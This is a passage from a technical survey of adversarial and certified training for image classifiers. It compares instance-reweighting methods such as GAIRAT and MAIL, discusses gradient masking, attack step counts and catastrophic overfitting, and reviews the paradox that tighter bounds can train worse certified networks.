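Friendly adversarial training (FAT) weights all images equally but stops each attack early. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, it runs PGD until the network misclassifies the image and then trains on that point. An optional setting allows a few more steps. The underlying objective is to find the perturbed image with the lowest loss among those that the network gets wrong by at least a chosen amount ρ:

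minimise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and L(x + δ, y) − minⱼ L(x + δ, j) ≥ ρ.

Stopping PGD early keeps training images from landing deep inside another class's region and saves the remaining steps. As the network becomes more robust, the attacks need more steps and so become stronger. For input A, FAT would train on a point 6/255 away, just past the boundary at 5/255. For input B, it would use the full budget and train on a point that the network still classifies correctly.

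Instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT) and customized adversarial training (CAT) adjust the perturbation budget instead. IAAT stores a budget for each image and updates it as follows:

1. Attack the image with a slightly larger budget. If the attack fails, move to the larger budget.
2. If it succeeds, attack with the current budget. If that attack fails, keep the current budget.
3. If both succeed, move to a slightly smaller budget.

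It then averages the result with the stored value to avoid sudden changes. CAT starts from a budget of zero and raises it whenever an attack with a slightly larger budget fails. It also softens the training label as the budget grows, so the network doesn't have to be fully confident about heavily perturbed images.

These budgets are crude distance estimates, unlike a step count, but they depend on the attack just as a step count does. For input B, every attack to the right fails, so both methods would raise the budget past the true margin of 3/255. Ding and colleagues' theorem implies that training with a budget above the margin no longer protects that margin.

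### Weighting by output margins

Wang and colleagues replaced the step count with a gap between probabilities in their method MAIL, or margin-aware instance reweighting learning. Let p be the network's class probabilities. The score and weight of an image are

PM = p_y − max p_j over wrong classes j, and w = 1 / (1 + exp(γ(PM − b))).

The setting b controls where the weight starts to fall, and γ controls how sharply. Wang and colleagues tested the score on both unaltered and perturbed images, and used the perturbed ones in their main experiments. Either version of the score adds almost no computation.

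This score is continuous and depends only on where the attack ends, whereas a step count also depends on the path the attack takes. But the score is still a gap between outputs. Suppose the true class's lead falls by s for every 1/255 that an input changes. If the margin is d/255, an attack that uses the full budget of 8/255 leaves a lead of s(d − 8). The sign of this lead shows whether the margin is above or below the budget, but its size also depends on s.

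| | Input C | Input D |
|---|---|---|
| Decision margin | 6/255 | 4/255 |
| Fall in the lead per 1/255 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Lead after the attack | −1 | −0.4 |
| PM with two classes | −0.46 | −0.20 |
| Weight with γ = 10 and b = −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

D is closer to the boundary than C, but C gets about nine times as much weight. Wang and colleagues used the settings in the last row for MAIL-AT, their reweighted version of PGD training. For TRADES and MART they used γ = 2 and b = 0, which limits the ratio between any two weights to about 7.4.

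### Results under strong attacks

In its designers' tests, GAIRAT appeared clearly better than ordinary adversarial training on the same wide residual network, WRN-32-10. At the best point in each training run, its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 57.81%, compared with 51.96% for ordinary adversarial training. At the end of training, the figures were 53.76% and 46.73%.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the GAIRAT network and multiplied its scores by ten while running the same attack. Its robust accuracy fell to 43.89%, below the 46.73% of ordinary adversarial training. The same change made the attack weaker against the ordinary network, which kept 52.61%. Running PGD for 200 steps with a small step size had barely lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy, so the usual check of adding more iterations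 would have missed the problem.

This is gradient masking, but the remedy is to multiply the scores, whereas for networks with very large scores it was to divide them. A likely explanation is that GAIRAT's scores are close together. The cross-entropy gradient averages the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. If one wrong class scores 0.5 above each of eight others, it gets only 17% of the weight, so the attack follows a mix of nine directions. Multiplying the scores by ten raises that class's share to 95%.

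AutoAttack lowered GAIRAT's results further. The table combines Wang and colleagues' tests on two networks with Xu and colleagues' comparison on WRN-28-10. All of them use CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training method | ResNet-18 (Wang) | WRN-32-10 (Wang) | WRN-28-10 (Xu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.90% | 48.46% | 53.20% |
| GAIRAT | 33.35% | 40.30% | 38.16% |
| MAIL-AT | 44.22% | 47.10% | – |
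| FAT | 43.90% | 47.48% | – |
| TRADES | 48.10% | 53.40% | 54.28% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 50.60% | 53.90% | 50.14% |

GAIRAT is 8 to 15 points behind PGD training on all three networks. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it trailed by 2.4 points at a budget of 2/255 and 6.6 at 4/255, so the reweighted network has fewer medium and large margins. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT resists PGD better than other attacks, and argue that no defence trained on one attack can be expected to stop them all. GAIRAT can still produce a robust network in some settings, such as a version trained with extra images that scored 59% under AutoAttack.

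FAT is about one point less robust than PGD training but two to three points more accurate on unaltered images, and it takes less computation. MAIL-TRADES beats TRADES by 2.5 points on ResNet-18 and 0.5 on WRN-32-10, but is 4.1 points behind in Xu and colleagues' test. They trained with weight averaging and early stopping, which may have left less for reweighting to improve. That could explain the lack of a gain, but is unlikely to explain a four-point loss.

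### Are the scores or the weights at fault?

Xu and colleagues attribute the weak results of GAIRAT and MAIL to their indirect approximations of the margin. Wang and colleagues applied different scores to the same three training methods, which allows a partial check of this explanation. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18, with the unweighted methods for comparison.

| Method | No weights | Step count | Output margin, unaltered image | Output margin, perturbed image |
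|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.90% | 36.32% | 44.25% | 44.10% |
| MART | 48.40% | 46.00% | 46.70% | 47.20% |
| TRADES | 48.10% | 44.40% | 49.52% | 50.60% |

Output margins did better than step counts in every comparison, by up to eight points, so the choice of score seems to matter. But the formula that turns scores into weights also changed, and that may account for some of the gain. PGD training weighted by step count is the same method as GAIRAT, which scored 33.35% in the same paper's other table, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence.

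The better score still didn't make weighting worthwhile for PGD training or MART. Both were more robust with no weights at all.

The masking also persisted after the score changed. On WRN-32-10, MAIL-AT's robust accuracy was 58.86% under 100-step PGD and 47.10% under AutoAttack, a gap of 11.8 points. The gap was 18.4 points for GAIRAT and 1.0 for unweighted PGD training. This suggests that the weighting is a cause, and Hitaj and colleagues also attribute the masking to the reweighted loss. When easy images have almost no weight, training does little to separate their class scores, which would leave those scores close together. MAIL-TRADES uses milder weights and keeps an unweighted loss on unaltered images, and its gap was 3.5 points.

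DyART finds distances with a boundary search, but putting extra weight on small margins didn't improve its robust accuracy at 8/255 either. Weighting may therefore help little even when the distances are good.

A direct test would use one formula to compute weights from step counts, output margins, and distances from FAB, then compare each set with the same weights shuffled at random among the images. If the shuffled weights did as much damage as the weights from step counts, the scores would not be the cause. None of these studies included such a test.

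### When output margins rank inputs well

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) introduced margin consistency and measured how well logit margins rank inputs by decision margin. A network is perfectly margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs, the one with the larger logit margin also has the larger decision margin. The study proves that a network has this property if and only if, for every perturbation budget, some cut-off on the logit margin separates the vulnerable inputs from the robust ones.

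The study covered 19 robust CIFAR-10 networks and 13 robust CIFAR-100 networks, mostly from RobustBench. It estimated ℓ∞ margins with untargeted FAB on all 10,000 test images. As a check, it compared the share of correctly classified images with margins above 8/255 to robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

Kendall's τ measures the agreement between the two rankings. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so a τ of 0.74 means about 87% of pairs agree. The table also shows how well the logit margin detects vulnerable inputs, which are those with margins below 8/255. False alarms are the share of robust inputs flagged when the cut-off is set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

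| Networks | Kendall's τ | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks | 0.68–0.82 | 13–33% |
| 13 CIFAR-100 networks | 0.74–0.85 | 12–30% |
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 83% |
| DyART, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83% |

For most networks, then, a single forward pass gives a useful warning that would otherwise require an attack. The score also reduces the computation needed to test a network. After running FAB on only 500 images to set the cut-off, *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* estimated robust accuracy on the whole CIFAR-10 test set to within 3.1 points for all 17 consistent networks, and usually to within two. The errors for MMA and DyART were 14.7 and 11.1 points.

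The exceptions are the two networks whose training directly targets decision margins. DyART's network is among the most robust in the group, so a lack of robustness doesn't explain them. Nor does margin training always produce an exception, since an MMA network trained and tested in the ℓ2 norm had a τ of 0.66. The logit margin ranks inputs well when the true class's lead falls at a similar rate between each input and the boundary. Training on boundary points may make these rates more uneven, but the study didn't test this.

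It did find a partial remedy, which was to train a small network on 5,000 training images to predict FAB's distances from the classifier's internal features. The predicted margins raised τ to 0.57 for MMA and 0.62 for DyART, and reduced DyART's false alarms from 83% to 33%. Each later check takes little computation, but training the network first requires running FAB on thousands of images, which takes much more.

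The study included ResNet-18 networks trained with PGD, MART and TRADES, the three methods that MAIL reweights, and their τ values were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.74. MAIL starts reweighting only after 74 epochs of equal weights, by which time the network should be fairly robust. MAIL's scores on unaltered images therefore probably put most pairs in the right order, yet weighting by them didn't help PGD training or MART. This suggests that poor ranking was not MAIL's main problem, although the comparison is imperfect because the study used logits instead of probabilities, and finished networks instead of partly trained ones.

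A score that ranks inputs well in a finished network isn't necessarily safe to use in training. It may stop ranking them well once training rewards the score itself, because training would again reward higher scores that don't reflect larger margins.

### Predicting which networks will fail a longer attack

Measurements that take little compute can also help decide which networks need tests that take more. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a ten-step PGD attack can predict how much worse a network will do under 200 steps. The perturbation size stays the same, and "budget" in the title refers to the number of steps.

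For a correctly classified image, let M be the true class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. Let L be the largest fall in that lead that the gradient predicts within the allowed perturbation size. Let D₁ be the actual fall after one step along that gradient, and D₁₀ the fall after ten steps of PGD. Three ratios describe the result:

- **Slack** is M/L, which equals the first-order estimate of the distance to that class, divided by the perturbation size.
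- **Shortfall** is (L − D₁)/L, the part of the predicted fall that the single step failed to achieve.
- **Drift** is (D₁₀ − D₁)/L, the extra fall that the longer attack found.

The image survives if slack + shortfall − 1 − drift is positive. For example, if M = 3, L = 2, D₁ = 1.2 and D₁₀ = 2.4, the slack is 1.5, the shortfall is 0.4 and the drift is 0.6. The total is 0.3, so the image survives ten steps. It would not survive 200 steps if they raised the drift above 0.9.

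Huang and colleagues tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a new final layer for 100 ImageNet classes, in the ℓ2 norm at a perturbation size of 0.25. One vision transformer kept 60.1% of its correct predictions after ten attack steps but only 8.4% after 200. Across the 42 networks, median drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the further drop by 200 steps. The correlation was −0.006 for the share of images that survived ten steps and −0.020 for slack. Seventeen networks dropped by at least 20 percentage points between ten and 200 steps. Running the longer test on only the 11 networks with the highest drift would have identified 11 of these, compared with five if the 11 with the highest survival rates had been chosen.

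The first-order estimate therefore barely predicts which networks will collapse under a longer attack. Drift helps predict this because it measures how much an attack gains by leaving the initial gradient direction, and networks where ten steps gain a lot tend to be the ones where 200 steps gain more. Drift also predicted failures at larger perturbation sizes, though less well. Over ten pairs of sizes, the average rank correlation between drift at the smaller size and new failures at the larger one was 0.615, using a 50-step attack.

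These networks had no adversarial training, so the result may not carry over to robust ones. Huang and colleagues also tested four robust networks, but at such a small perturbation size none lost any accuracy between 10 and 200 steps, so there was no loss to predict.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of added weights in the vision transformer to reduce drift without giving up much slack or shortfall. The share of correct predictions that remained correct after 200 steps rose from 8.3% to 37.9%, compared with 33.2% for an established method that makes the network more linear around each input. Each training step needs a ten-step attack to measure the drift, so the method is no longer a low-computation substitute, and they didn't compare it with PGD training using the same amount of computation.

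## Whether more search or tighter bounds during training give more robust models

Few experiments have varied only the accuracy of a margin estimate, but researchers have often varied the accuracy of two related calculations: the search for the worst perturbation in fixed-budget adversarial training, and the bound in certified training, which aims for networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. More search helps until the attack can use its whole budget, then adds almost nothing. Tighter bounds have often produced worse networks than looser ones, apparently because they make the training loss harder to minimise.

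### How many attack steps training needs

A PGD attack with K steps takes K forward and backward passes, and updating the parameters takes one more, so doubling K nearly doubles the computation. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs with different numbers of steps and different budgets. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

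| PGD steps in training | Passes per update | Training budget 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 14.2% | 17.8% | 20.1% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 5 | 20.7% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 17 | 21.0% | 37.6% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| 32 | 33 | 20.8% | 37.3% | 48.9% | 45.3% |

With a training budget of 8/255, lengthening the attack from four steps to 16 adds almost 15 points, but going to 32 adds nothing measurable. With a budget of 16/255, the longer attack lowers robust accuracy by 3.4 points and accuracy on unaltered images from 68.4% to 58.5%.

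Part of the early gain probably comes from larger rather than better-aimed perturbations. Training with two attack steps and a budget of 8/255 gave 20.1% robust accuracy and 90.5% accuracy on unaltered images, close to the 21.0% and 90.1% from 16 steps and a budget of 2/255. Four steps at 8/255 similarly came close to 16 steps at 4/255. This would happen if each step were about 1/255, because a short attack could not reach the edge of a large budget.

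Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, largely avoided this problem by using steps of a sixth of the budget. Twelve such steps can cross the whole allowed range from any starting point. The CIFAR-10 networks they trained with between 10 and 40 steps were about equally robust. Step size mattered more. With 20 steps, steps of a half or a quarter of the budget produced the most robust networks, and steps of an eighth produced the least robust.

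### Catastrophic overfitting

If ten steps are about as good as 40, one might be enough. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the full budget ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Training on these images needs only two passes per update, but robust accuracy can suddenly drop to zero during training while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, is much more abrupt than robust overfitting.

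*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) describes a ResNet-18 with single-step training that classified 92.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. It classified 96.9% correctly after the single-step attack perturbed them, so the attack was making images easier to classify. Under AutoAttack, the network's robust accuracy was 0%.

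The single-step attack relies on the loss rising linearly along the step, and training can make this false. Suppose the loss peaks 2/255 away from an image and then falls, so that it is low at 8/255. The gradient at the image points towards the peak, but the full step of 8/255 overshoots it. Training then uses a harmless image and never corrects the error at 2/255.

The failure depends on the budget. A PreAct ResNet-18 with single-step training on CIFAR-10 reaches 54.0% under AutoAttack when training and testing both use 6/255, but 0% when both use 8/255. Several changes prevent the collapse at 8/255:

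- **Random start and a smaller step.** Wong and colleagues combined these with early stopping. In the tests by Sriramanan and colleagues, their method reached 43.1% under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18, compared with 44.6% for multi-step PGD training.
- **More noise.** Adding random noise of up to twice the budget before the step, without clipping the result back to the budget, gives 44.4% on the PreAct ResNet-18.
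- **Gradient alignment.** A penalty on differences between the gradient at an image and at a nearby random point gives 44.1%, but takes about three times as much computation as plain single-step training.
- **Random scaling.** Multiplying the perturbation by random numbers between 0 and 1 also prevents the collapse.

Random scaling helps single-step training even though it weakens the attack. It probably works because the perturbed images no longer all lie at the edge of the budget, so training can also find loss peaks closer to the image. Single-step training therefore needs a more accurate attack less than it needs perturbed images that keep exposing the network's errors as the network changes.

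At perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 4/255, plain single-step training produces models as robust as those trained with added noise or gradient alignment. The loss is closer to linear over such short distances, so a longer search finds little that a single step misses.

### When a strong attack comes too early

Wang, Ma and colleagues also asked when in training an accurate search matters. They measured how close an attack is to a local maximum of the loss, using a quantity they call the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If δ is the current perturbation and g is the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image, then for the ℓ∞ norm

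FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩.

The FOSC is the largest further increase in loss that the gradient predicts within the budget. For an image with two values, suppose the budget is ε = 8, the current perturbation is δ = (8, 2) and the gradient is g = (3, −1), measuring changes in steps of 1/255. The allowed perturbation with the largest dot product with g is (8, −8), which gives 32. The current perturbation gives 22, so the FOSC is 10. The FOSC is zero at a local maximum but, like DyART's optimality check, it doesn't show whether a better maximum exists elsewhere.

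During PGD training, the attack reached low FOSC values more easily in the early epochs than in later ones. Wang, Ma and colleagues suspected that the network was overfitting to strong early attacks. They replaced PGD with the single-step attack for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the final network was more robust. Both attacks had the same perturbation budget, so the gain came from a less thorough search.

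They then developed a dynamic method that stops each image's attack once its FOSC falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5 and declines to zero by epoch 100. The table compares this method with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column uses PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is based on the gap between scores.

| Network and training | Unaltered | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner loss |
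|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, PGD | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Small network, dynamic | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| Wide network, PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide network, dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

The robustness gains shrink to between 0.5 and 0.9 points under the stronger attack, and the paper predates AutoAttack. Accuracy on unaltered images rises substantially for the small network but falls somewhat for the wide one. The evidence that strong early attacks reduce final robustness is therefore only suggestive, though it fits Ding and colleagues' finding that training with a large budget works much better if it grows gradually.

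A theorem in the same paper describes how search errors limit training. If every attack has a FOSC of at most δ, the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss after T updates is at most

A/√T + Bδ,

where A and B depend on the network, the data and the noise in the updates. The first term falls with more training, and the second falls only with a better search. When Bδ is already much smaller than A/√T, improving the search hardly changes the bound. The proof assumes that the loss has a single peak within each image's budget, so it doesn't cover attacks that get stuck at the wrong peak.

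### Changing what the attack maximises

A perfect search can still miss a misclassified input if it maximises the wrong quantity. Mianjy and Arora give the example of an input whose three class scores are its three values, (3, 2, 1), and whose true class is the first. The ℓ2 budget is 0.7078, just enough to change the prediction. The shift (−0.501, 0.5, 0) gives scores of (2.499, 2.5, 1), so the classifier is wrong, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.799. The shift (−0.5, 0.48, 0.12) gives scores of (2.5, 2.48, 1.12). The classifier is still right, but the loss is higher, at 0.803, because raising the third score also increases cross-entropy.

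For two classes, Mianjy and Arora's alternative is to reflect the loss used by the attack. If z is the true class's lead, ordinary training uses log(1 + e^−z) for both the attack and the parameter update. Mianjy and Arora keep it for the update, but their attack maximises −log(1 + e^z). Both functions rise as z falls, so the same perturbation maximises both, but their gradients can differ greatly in size. At z = 5, the gradient size is 0.007 for the ordinary loss and 0.993 for the reflected one, so an attack whose steps depend on gradient size moves much faster with the reflected loss.

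Reflecting the loss made a large difference for a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. With ordinary training, its error was 0.3% under ℓ2 PGD and 25.6% under the reflected version. Training with the reflected attack reduced the error under that attack from 3.4% to 0.8%. With more than two classes, the reflected attack targets the most probable wrong class. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, reflecting the loss changed robust accuracy by at most 0.6 points across 16 combinations of budget and step count, with no consistent direction. ℓ∞ PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a larger gradient doesn't help it.

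Sriramanan and colleagues changed the objective in another way. Their guided adversarial margin attack (GAMA) maximises the highest wrong-class probability minus the true class's probability, plus

λ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖²,

where p is the vector of class probabilities. The extra term favours directions in which the probabilities have already moved, and λ falls to zero during a long attack. With 100 iterations on ten robust CIFAR-10 networks, GAMA always found a lower robust accuracy than FAB, in about a sixth of the time.

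In multi-step training, the better attack made little difference. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Guided adversarial training (GAT) uses one guided step.

| Training method | Attack steps | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues' method | 1 | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| GAT | 1 | 47.3% | 50.3% |
| PGD training | Several | 44.6% | – |
| TRADES | 10 | 48.8% | 53.2% |
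| TRADES, GAMA in alternate updates | 10 | 49.6% | 53.3% |

GAMA added 0.9 points to TRADES on the smaller network and 0.1 on the larger. GAT's lead over the other single-step method is much larger, but it can't be credited to the attack alone. GAT also penalises differences between the network's outputs on unaltered and perturbed images, which smooths the network and makes a single attack step more reliable. GAT also beats PGD training on ResNet-18, which suggests that the training loss mattered more than the length of the search.

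Sriramanan and colleagues argue that the strength of the attack limits single-step training, while the amount of data limits multi-step training. The large gains from generated images support the claim about multi-step training.

Better attack objectives can still save computation. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) starts APGD with cross-entropy and then switches to a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. On one wide CIFAR-10 network, this attack measured a robust accuracy of 67.7% in 276 seconds. APGD with cross-entropy alone measured 70.3% in about the same time, and targeted APGD measured 67.3% in 1,938 seconds. The paper tests only networks that were already trained, so the effect on training is unknown.

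### Replacing the attack with a guaranteed bound

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss within a perturbation budget. Certified training instead minimizes an upper bound, which it computes from a lower bound on the true class's lead over the other classes. If the bound on the lead is positive, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network. Computing the smallest lead exactly would need a solver like those for exact margins, so certified training uses relaxations, which replace the set of the network's possible outputs with a larger but simpler one.

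The simplest relaxation is interval bound propagation, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as central to all recent leading methods. It tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. If a layer's inputs have interval centres μ and half-widths r, and the layer has weights W and biases b, the intervals for its outputs have

centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

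where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero. This takes little computation, but it loses track of which values can occur together.

A classifier with one input x and one ReLU illustrates the loss of accuracy. Let the true class's lead be

φ(x) = 2 + x − 2 ReLU(x),

which equals 2 − |x|. At x = 0 with a budget of 1, the lowest possible lead is 1, so the classifier is robust. Interval bounds give −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 1, so the lowest lead they allow is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. This combines x = −1 with a ReLU output of 1, which can't happen.

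A tighter relaxation keeps the link between a ReLU's input and output. Between −1 and 1, the ReLU never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2. Substituting this line gives

φ(x) ≥ 2 + x − (x + 1) = 1,

which is exactly right. In larger networks, such bounds are usually tighter than intervals but rarely exact.

### The certified-training paradox

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five relaxations. DeepZ bounds each undecided ReLU between two parallel sloping lines. CROWN uses the same upper line but chooses between two lower lines. hBox keeps weighted sums exact but uses intervals for undecided ReLUs. CROWN-IBP uses intervals inside the network and CROWN for the output.

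Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness by applying each relaxation to one ordinary MNIST network and calculating the area under the curve of certified accuracy against budget. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the method proves that the network's classification is correct. The last two columns show certified accuracy after training with each relaxation, at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 and 8/255.

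| Relaxation | Tightness | Loss can jump | Highly sensitive | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | No | No | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | Yes | No | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | Yes | Yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | No | Yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | Yes | Yes | 70.2% | Out of memory |

Interval bounds were the loosest relaxation, but training with them usually produced the best networks. A tighter relaxation did better in only one of six combinations of dataset and network, by 0.7 points.

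The problem must lie in the optimisation, at least for hBox. hBox's bounds are always at least as tight as interval bounds, so its best possible parameters certify at least as many images as the best possible ones for intervals. Gradient descent evidently fails to find hBox's best parameters. Jovanović and colleagues identify two likely reasons, which the middle columns show.

Some bounds jump as the parameters change. Consider y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a parameter. When w is zero or slightly negative, CROWN uses zero as the ReLU's lower line, so the lower bound on y is 1. When w is slightly positive, CROWN switches to the line x + w, and the lower bound drops to w. The true minimum is 1 in both cases, and interval bounds equal it. A relaxation that is tighter on average can therefore be looser for a particular unit.

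Suppose training tries to minimise this bound, starting at w = 0.3. The slope is 1, so gradient descent reduces w and the bound falls towards zero. If a step then takes w below zero, the bound jumps to 1, a change that the earlier gradients did not reflect. The slope there is zero, so training is stuck.

A bound is highly sensitive when a small change in the weights can affect it in a complicated way. As the first layer's weights move along a line, interval bounds are piecewise linear, while DeepZ and CROWN bounds follow ratios of polynomials. In the worst case, the degree of these polynomials can reach 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Such functions can have many poor local optima.

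Another experiment by Jovanović and colleagues separates the effect of tightness from that of jumps. They widened the interval before each ReLU in an MNIST network, either by a fixed amount ω on each side or by an amount that repeatedly rose or fell between 0 and ω and then jumped back. The table gives average certified accuracy over four runs.

| Extra width ω | Fixed widening | Widening with 1,000 jumps per unit |
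|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| 1.5 | 77.3% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 11.3% |

With fixed widening, looser bounds give worse results, so tightness helps when the loss stays continuous. If this experiment also used the widened bounds for certification, as the main experiments did, some of this decline comes from a looser test. The jumping bounds are never looser than the fixed ones at the same ω, yet models trained with them are only about as accurate as guessing. This is direct evidence that a more accurate estimate can be much worse to train on.

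Jovanović and colleagues also tried to fix the tighter relaxations. Removing jumps often made the bounds looser or more sensitive, and none of the modified versions performed better than interval bounds.

### Smoothing the loss

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) keeps the tight bounds and changes the optimisation. It replaces the loss at the current parameters with the average loss when random Gaussian noise is added to them, which turns a jump in the loss into a slope. In the example with w, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes gradient descent settle near w = 0.17 instead of crossing zero.

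Their first method, PGPE, estimates the slope by comparing the losses of pairs of networks with opposite noise, without using gradients. The table compares it with ordinary gradient training. DeepPoly is mathematically the same relaxation as CROWN. All the networks in the table have the same design, and one exact verifier measured the certified accuracy of them all, so differences in the final check don't affect the comparison.

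| Dataset and budget | Intervals, gradient | DeepPoly, gradient | Intervals, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With PGPE, the tighter bound gives better results in every row, which supports the view that the loss surface had kept it from helping before. But interval bounds with ordinary gradients remain best at both large budgets. PGPE also starts from a PGD-trained network and needs far more computation, so comparisons between optimisers are less controlled than comparisons within one.

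Their faster method, randomized gradient smoothing, averages the gradients at two noisy versions of the parameters. It takes about twice as long as ordinary DeepPoly training. On a deeper CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.2% to 54.9%, while training with intervals reached 45.4%. Even without smoothing, DeepPoly's tighter bounds led by almost eight points on this network, whereas intervals did better on the smaller one.

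Averaging gradients doesn't solve the problem at every jump. In the example with w, the gradient is 1 on one side of the jump and 0 on the other, so the average is positive and gradient descent still crosses the jump. The method's success suggests that jumps of this kind were not the only obstacle. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may contribute to the paradox.

### Where tight bounds help, and what the best methods use

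The paradox is strongest for large ℓ∞ budgets. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) found that a DeepZ-based method beat looser relaxations on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, and on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 perturbations. The paper measured robustness with AutoAttack, so these gains don't depend on how easy each network was to certify.

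They also compared certified training with ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, certified training was up to 15 points less robust on CIFAR-10 and up to 20 points less robust on Tiny ImageNet. It did better only on MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations. They attribute this to relaxations being loose, mainly for ReLUs that could be either on or off within the perturbation budget. Larger budgets leave more ReLUs undecided, and the resulting looseness lowers accuracy.

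The best certified methods now combine attacks with bounds. MTL-IBP uses the loss

αL_bound + (1 − α)L_attack,

where the interval bound gives L_bound and PGD gives L_attack. Because the true worst-case loss lies between them, some value of α would match it exactly. If the attack gives 0.5, the bound gives 3.0 and the truth is 0.6, that value is 0.04. In practice, researchers choose α for its results, not its accuracy. SABR, another method, uses PGD to choose a smaller box inside the budget and propagates intervals only through that box. Both give up the guarantee during training and leave the proof to a stronger verifier afterwards.

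MTL-IBP can produce much more accurate networks than interval training. For a large CIFAR-10 network, Balauca and colleagues list certified accuracy at 2/255 of 56.0% after interval training and 63.2% after MTL-IBP. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 67.5% to 78.8%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) improved such methods further by also training the network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained one.

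Differences between these methods are hard to interpret unless each method is carefully tuned. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned each method automatically and compared the best combinations of certified accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned and that recent progress was much smaller than papers had suggested, especially at large budgets. SABR generally did better when accuracy on unaltered images mattered most, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. Interval-based methods still had the best results overall. In November, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) repeated the conclusion that tighter relaxations don't necessarily improve training.

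### What carries over to distance estimates

The classifier with a lead of 2 − |x| shows why these results don't transfer directly. At x = 0, the decision margin is 2 because the nearest boundary points are at −2 and 2. With a budget of 1, the worst-case lead is also 1, but it is a gap between scores, not a distance. For a budget ε, interval bounds guarantee a lead of 2 − 3ε, so they prove robustness only up to a distance of 0.67, while the tighter relaxation proves it up to 2.

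PGD's plateau at 10 to 16 steps is little guide to how many iterations FAB needs in training, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from a longer boundary search. On this classifier, PGD with a budget of 1 only has to move to either end of the allowed range, while FAB has to find where the scores are equal. Even a poor PGD search gives training a perturbed image with a higher loss, but a poor boundary search may find no usable point, in which case DyART leaves that image out of its margin loss.

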